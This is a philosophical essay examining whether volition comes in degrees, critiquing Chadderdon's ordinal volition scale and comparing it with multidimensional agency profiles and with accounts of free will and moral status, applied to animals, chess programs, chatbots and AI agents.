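A chess program is one of the exceptions. Chadderdon acknowledges that it tries out moves "in Level 2.3 fashion" without having learned its moves or how to score them. It fails 2.0, so it can rank no higher than 1.1. He adds that it could even be placed at 0.0. That ranking would put Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a wind-up doll. His reason is that chess programs often sit idle until somebody presses a key or clicks a mouse.

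The doll should not have this advantage over a chess program. Somebody has to wind it up, just as somebody has to start an engine, and Chadderdon rates the engine as it is when running. A chess program should likewise be rated as it is once its opponent has moved. The thermostat also has to wait for the temperature to change. A programmer could remove the chess program's need to wait by having it play against itself whenever it had no opponent. This would raise its rating from 0.0 to 1.1 without changing how it selects a move.

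Honeybees are a different kind of exception. Chadderdon puts insects at 1.1 as an approximation, but notes that honeybees and ants may be able to learn from rewards, which would bring them to 2.0. Bees also live in large, organised societies and signal to one another where food is, so the answer to the question for 3.0, taken by itself, would easily be Yes. Under the rule, however, that question applies only if bees first show working memory, long-term memory and deliberation. Chadderdon ranks them low because their social behaviour seems mostly hard-wired, but the question for 3.0 does not depend on whether an animal learned its signals.

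A person can also have higher abilities on the scale while lacking a lower one. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, may understand everything around her and dictate a book by blinking. But she cannot pick anything up, so she fails 3.1 and gets a rating of 3.0, the same as a horse. Chadderdon could reply that he meant to rate kinds of organism, not individuals. But he also wants to rate machines, and a machine may not belong to a kind with typical abilities.

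Some of the sublevels depend on earlier ones. A system cannot have changing goals (1.1) without having goals (1.0), or store symbols (3.3) without using them (3.2). But a system can deliberate without learning, exchange signals without deliberating, and use language without having hands. Dennett's subsets are more plausible for animals, because natural selection produced all animals, whereas a chess program does what Popperian creatures do without having passed through the lower levels.

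### Rating chatbots and AI agents

Chadderdon suggested 0.0 for the chatbots of his time, such as ALICE and Jabberwacky, for the same reason as chess programs. That reason still applies to ChatGPT, which starts acting only when prompted, while game bots act continuously, as the philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) observes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. Under a strict reading of the rule, a present-day chatbot rates the same as a rock and below Grunt, the Quake III bot.

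The rating leaves out nearly everything interesting about the chatbot. The chatbot can use what somebody told it earlier in a conversation, which is a form of working memory, and its sentences have syntax. Philosophers disagree about whether those sentences also mean anything to the chatbot, as 3.2 seems to require.

If we treat the prompt like winding up a doll, the chatbot passes 0.1 and 0.2, and the next question is whether it has a goal. Dung thinks the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Chadderdon requires the target to be in the system's surroundings and denies goals to programs that only produce classifications or diagnoses, so he would probably rate the chatbot 0.2.

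An AI agent built from a language model may work for hours on a single instruction, such as to fix a faulty program, without waiting for another prompt. It edits the code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again, much as Voyager did in Minecraft. The agent passes 0.1 if being started by a person does not disqualify it, and its reactions to errors satisfy 0.2. It is trying to produce a working program (1.0), and when a test fails, it sets aside its main task to repair something (1.1).

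The agent's rating then depends on whether it learns. Chadderdon tests for this by putting a system back into a situation it has met before and seeing whether it behaves differently. Suppose the agent discovers that a certain command always fails and writes this in a file. It avoids the command next time if it has the file, but a fresh copy of the agent without the file makes the same mistake, because the language model itself has not changed.

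If the file is not part of the agent, the agent fails 2.0 and stays at 1.1 with the Pac-Man ghosts. If the file is part of the agent, it passes 2.0. It also keeps track of the current task (2.1), consults old records (2.2) and writes out alternative plans before acting on one (2.3). It exchanges messages with people or other agents (3.0). Moving files might count as handling objects (3.1), since Chadderdon would consider accepting a virtual chess piece. It uses language (3.2) and keeps written notes (3.3). Counting the file as part of the agent therefore raises it eight sublevels, to the top of the scale.

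A sceptic could question several of these answers. In particular, a written comparison of plans does not prove that the comparison determined what the agent did, and answering No at 2.3 would leave the agent at 2.2. Even so, a reasonable measure of the power to choose should not change an agent's rating from that of a ghost to that of a literate human, or back, because of a text file.

### What an ordinal scale leaves open

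Chadderdon calls his scale ordinal because he could see no unit for measuring volition. An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who won but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

The numbers on the scale only rank systems, which the decimal points make easy to forget. A system at 2.0 does not have twice the volition of a system at 1.0, and the step from 2.0 to 2.1 need not be as large as the step from 2.1 to 2.2. Replacing each number *x* with another number *f*(*x*) would work equally well, as long as *f*(*x*) > *f*(*y*) whenever *x* > *y*.

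Averages therefore have no fixed meaning. Suppose one laboratory has built two robots, rated 1.1 and 2.3, and another has built two that are both rated 2.0. Numbering the sublevels from 1 to 13 instead keeps every system in the same order, but it changes which laboratory has the higher average:

| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Chadderdon's numbers | 1.1 and 2.3, average 1.7 | 2.0 and 2.0, average 2.0 |
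| Places from 1 to 13 | 5 and 9, average 7 | 6 and 6, average 6 |

This limits one of the uses Chadderdon intended for the scale, which was to help artificial intelligence researchers gauge their progress. They can say that this year's robot passed a test that last year's robot failed, but not that progress has sped up or that they are halfway to human volition.

The scale also doesn't distinguish between systems at the same sublevel. A bacterium, a Pac-Man ghost and Grunt are all at 1.1, although Grunt's choice of behaviour depends on far more than the ghost's does.

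### Profiles instead of a ranking

Because containment has exceptions, it may be better to record each ability separately. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) similarly reject a single scale with, say, bees near the bottom and crows further up. They write that the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense".

They propose five dimensions instead:

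- the richness of an animal's perception;
- the richness of its evaluations, such as pleasure and pain;
- the unity of its experience at a single time;
- the continuity of its experience over time;
- its awareness of itself.

Species can be hard to rank even on a single dimension, such as richness of perception. Elephants probably have much richer experiences of smell than humans but less detailed experiences of sight, so we can't simply rank one above the other.

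Chadderdon's questions allow only Yes or No answers, but for some of the dimensions, experiments can reveal degrees. In one experiment that Birch and colleagues describe, rats had to enter a cold chamber to get a sugar solution. The sweeter the solution, the more cold they would tolerate, so they were weighing sweetness against cold. Comparing how finely different species make such trade-offs would be useful for studying volition too, whether or not the animals are conscious of the weighing.

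Dung applies the same approach to agency, mainly in artificial systems. His five dimensions are:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks certain states and tries to keep them when something disturbs them.
- **Autonomy:** it starts its own activity and, at higher levels, depends more on learning than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without somebody else's help.
- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another in order to reach a distant goal.
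- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons, which in the fullest sense means that it can reflect on them and endorse or reject them.

Dung keeps one part of Chadderdon's ordering, since he thinks a system needs at least a minimal goal to score on any other dimension. The dimensions are otherwise conceptually independent. *A* has more agency than *B* if *A* scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each scores higher than the other on some dimension, there is no overall answer to which has more agency.

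Three of the earlier examples show this. The scores below are illustrative and run from 0 to 2 on three of Chadderdon's features. They assume that honeybees do not compare possible actions.

| | Acts unprompted | Compares options | Uses language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess program | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each system scores highest in one column, so none matches or beats another in every column. Adding up the scores would put the chatbot first with 3 points, with the bee and the chess program at 2 each. But if acting unprompted counts double, the bee comes first with 4. If comparing options counts triple, the chess program comes first with 6 to the chatbot's 5. The scores are only ordinal, so these totals are no more meaningful than the laboratories' averages.

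But refusing to add up the dimensions creates a problem. Dung says that people with locked-in syndrome have high values on every dimension except efficacy, which they lack. A bacterium can affect the world without human help, so it scores higher than such a person on efficacy. By Dung's standard, we therefore can't say that the person has more agency than the bacterium, although almost everybody would. To agree with them, he would have to give efficacy less weight than reasoning and planning, and weighting all the dimensions would bring him back to a single ranking.

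Researchers also have to choose the dimensions. Dung uses five, while *Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight, including degrees of freedom, influence and adaptation. Birch and colleagues accept that their own dimensions could be divided further. The richness of vision, for example, depends on how much an animal sees at once, how small a difference it notices and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. They say researchers have to be pragmatic, because a list of every interesting difference would never end.

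These choices matter less for a profile than for a ranking. A reader who thinks Dung left out something important can add it and keep the rest, whereas moving one of Chadderdon's questions can change the rating of every system that fails it. A profile also describes the locked-in patient better, because it records what she can still do. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise recommends thinking of agency in several dimensions instead of looking for a single standard definition.

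### The single line as a research tool

Chadderdon writes that the objection to using a single line may be among the most legitimate, and that such a line is probably not the most accurate model of volition. He admits that many of the features, including short-term and long-term memory, probably evolved together, and that his order assumes a hierarchy of animals from insects up to literate humans. He defends the line as a research tool because it lists the components of human-like volition and suggests an order in which to build them.

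The list is the part of this defence that holds up best, and Chadderdon says it would be useful even to people who disagreed with the order. The order has been a less reliable guide to engineering. He suggested developing systems that deliberate before attempting systems that truly understand language, and he doubted that true symbol use was possible without the earlier levels. Engineers have since built chatbots that use language fluently but do nothing until prompted. He could answer that chatbots do not truly understand what they write, but he would then need to explain in his test for 3.2 what understanding adds to fluent use.

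A researcher can also use a scale and a profile together. In *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis rate artificial agents on ConsScale, a scale inspired by the development of consciousness. They also show an agent's cognitive abilities graphically to help with comparisons.

Raptis and Karamanos (2016) reuse most of Chadderdon's questions in *An Artificial Volition Architecture for Autonomous Robotics*, a design for a robot with a will of its own, but call the result a scale of "awareness", which Chadderdon had deliberately left out. They point out that robotic arms can already pick up objects but are otherwise only modal automata, so they move the question about picking up objects down to Level 1. In its place they ask whether the system tries to escape from captivity and whether it can make less intelligent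 agents carry out a task.

Raptis and Karamanos also say that the hierarchy is "not strictly necessary", at least for artificial agents. They aim for a robot that would resist captivity without necessarily having all the abilities below that level. They add the new question because they think will is certain only when an agent resists somebody or something. That seems too narrow, since a prisoner who decides to stay when the door is open also chooses. But their design, which they describe only in outline, treats Chadderdon's questions as a list of separate abilities that a machine need not acquire in order.

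## Volition as a yes-or-no property and as a matter of degree

A scale of volition makes sense only if volition comes in degrees. Chadderdon's argument that it does has three steps:

1. A permissive definition puts thermostats in the same class as people.
2. A strict definition excludes animals that seem to choose.
3. Volition is therefore a graded property.

The simple definition is permissive. Chadderdon also considers a looser one, which requires only some ongoing activity of a system's own, but rejects it because it would count clocks, plants and perhaps even bodies of water as volitional. He finds it too restrictive to require that a system ponder questions in words and plan its actions before committing to any of them, because mammals without language may still deliberate when they forage or find their way back to their lairs. He thinks one could make a case even for insects. Treating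 volition as a matter of degree appeals to him because it fits the permissive and strict usages into one concept.

### Whether a shared class is a problem

A blue whale weighs several million times as much as a mouse, but the two are equally mammals because "mammal" doesn't describe size. Under the simple definition, thermostats and people could likewise both count as volitional, with other words, such as "learns" and "deliberates", describing the differences between them.

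This comparison is a little unfair to Chadderdon. If we know that an animal is a mammal, we can predict that it is warm-blooded and that the females produce milk, but if we know only that a system meets the simple definition, we can predict almost nothing except that some internal state affects its behaviour. That is a good reason to look for a more demanding definition, but not to think that volition has degrees.

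### Strict definitions and the middle ground

A definition that required deliberation in words would exclude babies as well as dogs. Other strict conditions have similar results. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, propose that one hallmark of agency is the ability to break a tie by creating a reason. In an example they take from the philosopher Ruth Chang, somebody has equally good reasons to become a trapeze artist and to become a philosopher. She could toss a coin or go through her reasons again, but she could also create a new reason by committing herself to treating her secret love of sequins as a reason for the trapeze. Swanepoel and Corks argue that current AI systems cannot do this. Dogs and babies presumably can't either, so if volition required this ability, few of the things that seem to choose would have it.

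A defender of a strict definition could accept that result and say that dogs only seem to choose. Chadderdon can offer little argument against this position, since he concedes that whether a definition is too permissive or too restrictive depends on "individual tastes".

The step from the first two claims to the third has a larger gap. If one definition admits too much and another admits too little, a definition between them might still be right. The earlier conditions fill some of the space:

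| Condition for volition | Retractable pen | Thermostat | Dog | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can act differently in similar surroundings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a goal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns during its life | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberates in words | No | No | No | Yes |

Requiring learning would exclude the thermostat but include both the dog and the human, as Chadderdon's two complaints demand. It may still be the wrong condition, since a self-tuning missile would meet it and a patient who cannot form lasting memories might not. The book chapter *Free Will* offers another candidate, distinguishing the inflexible autonomy of a light bulb from the adaptive autonomy of living things. Chadderdon would have to show that every such condition fails, but he moves from the two extremes to the scale without doing so.

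A learning condition puts dogs in the same class as people who plan their careers. Anyone who objects to this would have to object to every class whose members differ a great deal, such as mammals.

### Where "more" makes sense

A property comes in degrees if one thing can have more of it than another. If volition is the power to choose and control one's own actions, at least part of it comes in degrees, because control clearly does. A tired driver has less control over what she does than a rested one, and children gradually gain control of their tempers. It is less clear whether choosing comes in degrees. If a rat and a dog each turn left at a fork, it is hard to see what it would mean for the dog to have chosen more than the rat did.

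Chadderdon describes higher degrees of volition mostly in terms of control. As volition grows, he writes, a system responds to subtler differences in its surroundings and its internal state. It gets better at perceiving its own condition and at recognising patterns over time, which lets it make predictions. It also meets its goals more often.

These abilities vary by degree, so they support grading volition better than the argument from the two extremes does. However, improving them doesn't always seem to increase volition. A thermostat with a more accurate sensor responds to subtler differences and keeps the room closer to its target. By these measures it has more volition, but most people would say that it only works better.

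### "Tall" and "wet"

Linguists distinguish two kinds of graded adjective, so even if volition comes in degrees, whether a thermostat is volitional depends on which kind of adjective "volitional" is.

"Tall" needs a standard of comparison. A man who is 1.9 metres tall is tall for a man, but a tree of that height is short for a tree. "Wet" needs no such standard, because any amount of water above zero makes a towel at least slightly wet. One toddler can be taller than another without either being tall, but a towel that is wetter than another must be wet.

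Let *v*(*x*) be the amount of volition that *x* has. If "volitional" works like "wet", then

*x* is volitional if *v*(*x*) > 0.

If it works like "tall", then

*x* is volitional for a member of class *C* if *v*(*x*) > *θ*,

where *θ* is the standard for that class.

Chadderdon compares volition to being tall or bald, but his scale treats it more like being wet, since having any goal is enough for some volition. A thermostat therefore has a little volition. This answers the complaint that the simple definition makes thermostats as volitional as people, but not the objection that thermostats don't choose at all.

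If "volitional" worked like "tall", a thermostat would not be volitional by the standard for animals but might be by the standard for household appliances, much as a man of average height is tall for a jockey. This avoids calling thermostats volitional without qualification, but the question "Is a thermostat volitional?" then has no answer until somebody specifies a comparison class.

A possible compromise is that a thermostat has some volition without being volitional, just as every toddler has some height without being tall. This distinction could also explain why Chadderdon writes that Deep Blue and Mycin, an early medical program, "fail to convince us that they possess volition", partly because they don't learn. He says that thermostats have volition, though they don't learn either, so he may have had a higher standard in mind for Deep Blue and Mycin, which a system must reach before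 people are comfortable calling it volitional.

### Degrees and vague boundaries

It is easy to confuse being graded with being vague. A vague word has borderline cases, in which someone could know all the relevant facts and still be unsure whether the word applies. "Tall" is both graded and vague, but the two can come apart:

| | Sharp boundary | Vague boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Comes in degrees | Acidic | Tall |
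| Does not come in degrees | Even, said of a number | Mammal, over evolutionary history |

Acidity comes in degrees, as lemon juice is more acidic than coffee, but it also has a sharp threshold. At 25°C, a solution is acidic only if its pH is below 7. No mammal alive today is more of a mammal than another, but mammals evolved so gradually from earlier animals that no generation was obviously the first.

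A row of a hundred devices could begin with a thermostat and end with a machine as complicated as the Quake III bot Grunt, with each device having one more sensor or rule than the one before. A person who thinks that Grunt chooses and the thermostat doesn't will find it hard to say where in the row choice begins. This difficulty is evidence that "chooses" is vague, but volition could still be a yes-or-no property with borderline cases. The vagueness does not show that the fiftieth device has half as much volition as the last, or even more than the tenth.

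In his supplementary material, Chadderdon writes that volition and consciousness are best explained by "graded scales rather than hard-threshold definitions". But each yes-or-no question on his scale sets a threshold, and the question about goals decides whether a system has any volition. Anyone who cannot decide whether a river has a goal therefore cannot decide whether it has volition, just as with a yes-or-no definition. Grading does make each answer matter less, because a system that narrowly fails one question can still rank above a rock.

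### What increases when free will does

List assumes that his three conditions for free will are individually necessary and together sufficient, so a system that fails any of them has no free will. Systems that meet all three can still differ in how rich or narrow their agency is, how much scope for choice they have, and how much they control their actions. List therefore concludes that judgements of free will may come in degrees.

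On this account, "free" is like "acidic" in that it doesn't apply to some things at all and applies to others in different degrees. People can have more free will than apes, while thermostats, which List excludes, have none. This is a more natural way to grade choice than saying that thermostats have a tiny amount.

List also treats initiative as a continuum, where a system's position depends on how complex, flexible and long-term its objectives are. He compares a system that acts only when prompted to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant. At the other end, he imagines a military drone that watches a coastline over a long period and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance.

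McCarthy (2000) writes that free will is "not an all-or-nothing thing" and describes more exactly what varies. One part is external. For an agent *P* in a situation *s*, he defines

Poss(*P*, *s*) = {*x* | Can(*P*, *x*, *s*)},

which is the set of all results *x* that the agent can bring about. His example is East Germany, which denied its citizens choices but did not deny them the kind of free will that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics.

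A citizen who gains the right to travel and keeps all her existing options has a larger set of options than before. It is harder to compare someone who is free to travel but not to vote with someone who is free to vote but not to travel, because neither set contains the other. Counting the options would not settle which person is freer, since a choice among fifty brands of soap does not make up for having no choice of career.

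The set also depends on the meaning of "can". McCarthy illustrates this by imagining that somebody cuts a person's connection to the world at different places and replaces her signals there:

- With a cut at the joints, she can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would carry her over it.
- With a cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, she cannot jump over a building, because her muscles are too weak. But she can ride a unicycle, since the right nerve signals would make her do it.
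- With a cut where decisions leave an imagined organ of will, she cannot telephone the president on his secret number, because the rest of her brain doesn't know it.

McCarthy advises against looking for a single best meaning of "can", since each meaning is useful in some circumstances. If he is right, how much a person can do depends on which meaning is used.

The set of outcomes an agent can bring about is a poor measure of its volition, because it ignores how the agent decides. A thermostat connected to a power station's cooling system could bring about far more than the same thermostat on a living-room wall, but it would not be any better at choosing.

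The internal part of McCarthy's account offers better candidates for degrees of volition than the number of things a system can bring about, because it describes differences in how systems choose. A human chess player compares the consequences of moves in detail, while a typical chess program compares only their scores. McCarthy also imagines a robot that notices it has too few options and acts to have more next time.

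### Sloman's many distinctions

McCarthy adds that some agents have free will "of different kinds" from others. The philosopher Aaron Sloman had already taken this idea further, in a posting titled "How to dispose of the free will issue". It appeared in AIList Digest (1988), an electronic newsletter on artificial intelligence. He denied that there is any well-defined distinction between systems whose choices are free and systems whose choices are not. Anybody who examines possible designs in detail will find many smaller distinctions instead. His list includes:

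- whether an agent can store and compare several motives at once, or has only one at a time;
- whether all its motives come from a single goal, such as winning a game, or from independent sources such as thirst and curiosity;
- whether experience changes the mechanisms that produce its motives;
- whether it can examine those mechanisms and deliberately change them;
- whether parts of the system can form their own goals and sometimes override the parts that control them;
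- whether it takes account of the well-being of others as well as its own.

Each distinction could define a different kind of freedom, which Sloman labels free(1), free(2) and so on. He thinks that if a system is free in one of these senses but not in another, there is no answer to whether it is *really* free. He compares this with asking what separates living things from everything else. That question may be acceptable for someone comparing mice and trees with stones and clouds, but it becomes pointless once viruses and complex molecules are included.

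Ordinary talk of free will still makes sense on this view. Someone who asks "Did you go of your own free will or did she make you go?" wants to know whether a particular kind of influence was at work. Someone who answers "I went of my own free will" denies that influence, but does not claim that the action had no causes.

Sloman's proposal differs even from grading on several dimensions. A higher score on any of Dung's dimensions of agency means having more of something that contributes to agency, but several of Sloman's distinctions don't rank designs in this way. An agent that cares about others is not obviously freer or less free than a selfish one, and it is unclear whether a robot becomes freer when its parts can override its central controller. Sloman gives eleven contrasts between two designs, along with a further group about self-knowledge. If the eleven were independent, they would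 allow 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations, although he acknowledges some overlap. There is no reason to expect that anyone could rank all of these from least to most free.

Sloman's conclusion that free will is a "non-issue" is too strong. The question can still have an answer in clear cases even though it has none in mixed ones. A retractable pen has none of the abilities on the list, and an adult human has most of them. Sloman allows biologists to define a precise technical concept and call it "life", so he can hardly object if researchers do the same with "volition", as long as they don't claim to have discovered what the word meant all along.

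His list also doesn't settle whether a thermostat is volitional. He applies his distinctions to agents, which he describes as behaving systems "with something like motives", and he defers explaining what that phrase means. People who argue over whether a thermostat chooses are disagreeing about whether its target temperature is something like a motive.

*Fisher's Argument*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, discusses a different objection, which Fisher raises against Sloman and Boden. Fisher argues that scientific knowledge requires necessity while free action requires possibility, and that artificial intelligence can't resolve this conflict. If Fisher is right, no system in a deterministic world has any free will, so neither distinctions between designs nor differences of degree matter to it. Fisher assumes that free action requires more than a compatibilist thinks it does, so the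 objection will not persuade Chadderdon or McCarthy. But it shows that Sloman has not dissolved the problem for people who start from Fisher's assumption.

### Decisions that need a yes or a no

One might object that a graded notion of volition is no use for the decisions in which volition matters most. A court, for example, must either convict a defendant or not. Judges also distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, and a contract signed by a competent adult from one signed by someone who is drunk. List uses these two distinctions to illustrate his conditions for free will. Swanepoel and Corks write that whether something counts as an agent affects legislation, responsibility and punishment.

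The law regularly sets thresholds on things that come in degrees, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol level. Different decisions can also have different thresholds. A ten-year-old has enough control over her actions to choose her lunch, but not enough for a court to hold her to a mortgage. Measuring exactly how much control people have at each age would not be enough to decide where the law should draw the line, because that also depends on the consequences of drawing it too high or too low. Some of the relevant decisions are also matters of degree, since blame can be mild or severe and a prison sentence can be long or short.

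If volition comes in degrees, responsibility might too. Chadderdon connects a system's ownership of its internal state with a degree of responsibility for what it does. If this applied even at the bottom of his scale, a thermostat would be slightly responsible for a cold room.

List avoids this result by separating free will from moral responsibility. He uses free will to describe and explain what a system does, whereas responsibility is a moral matter. Free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will, although non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought. Chadderdon could adopt the same separation and say that thermostats have some volition but no responsibility, however low the threshold for volition.

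List argues that corporations and other suitably organised groups, which are not organisms, also meet his three conditions. He cites Kendy Hess, who holds that corporations act freely and are morally responsible for what they do. Presumably a corporation has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. If Hess is right, we could blame something that cannot be hurt, and responsibility may not require consciousness.

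### "Soft panpsychism" and moral status

Panpsychism is the view that everything has a mind, or at least some mental aspect. Chadderdon accepts that his approach leads to what he calls a "soft panpsychist" view. Given his functionalism, any physical system similar enough in organisation to a conscious animal must be conscious too. He applies this to groups as well as machines, and an earlier draft of his paper put societies on a fourth level, above literate humans.

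He even allows that thermostats may be "at least dimly aware" and have some kind of experience. He writes that we don't know what it is like to be a thermostat because each person's awareness belongs to a particular network of neurons and a particular body. He adds that we know even other people's minds by inference.

Functionalism does not commit him to the concession about thermostats. His condition is that a system be complex enough to process information in a way analogous to the processing behind animal consciousness, and a device that stores one bit does not come close to meeting it. The concession depends on a further assumption, that consciousness fades gradually as systems become simpler but never disappears entirely. He says elsewhere in the same document that the lower levels of volition may lack consciousness as most people understand it. A reader can therefore accept that a thermostat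 has a little volition without accepting that it has any experience.

This matters for moral status, which Kagan and colleagues describe as the basis of rights. Something has moral status, they explain, if it matters in itself and has interests. They recommend using the same words for any two systems with the same informational properties, whether they are made of neurons or silicon, but add that this concerns only how to describe the systems. Two systems can share a description without being morally equal, because moral status may depend on which properties a system has and how many.

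Without this separation, grading volition could have strange moral consequences. If moral importance were proportional to volition and a thermostat had a hundred-thousandth as much volition as a person, a million thermostats would matter as much as ten people. Chadderdon's scale does not support this calculation, because it is only ordinal. But someone who thought that any amount of volition conferred some moral status would still have to grant thermostats a little.

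Kagan and colleagues would not grant thermostats or video-game bots moral status for being volitional in this sense. Some philosophers regard agency as a core component of moral status, but moral status generally seems to require consciousness, so Kagan and colleagues conclude that only conscious agency would confer it. On their account, agency matters morally because a being can take an evaluative stance, which means having preferences, interests or values that guide what it does. The adaptive processing of their Class III is probably necessary for this but not sufficient, so a missile would not gain rights by tuning itself.

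Kagan and colleagues may still be giving agency too large a role. List imagines an "experience machine" that has experiences but chooses and controls nothing. If such a machine could be in pain, its pain would presumably matter even though it had no volition. Kagan and colleagues would then have to give up the claim that adaptive processing is necessary for moral status, or argue that nothing could feel pain without such processing.
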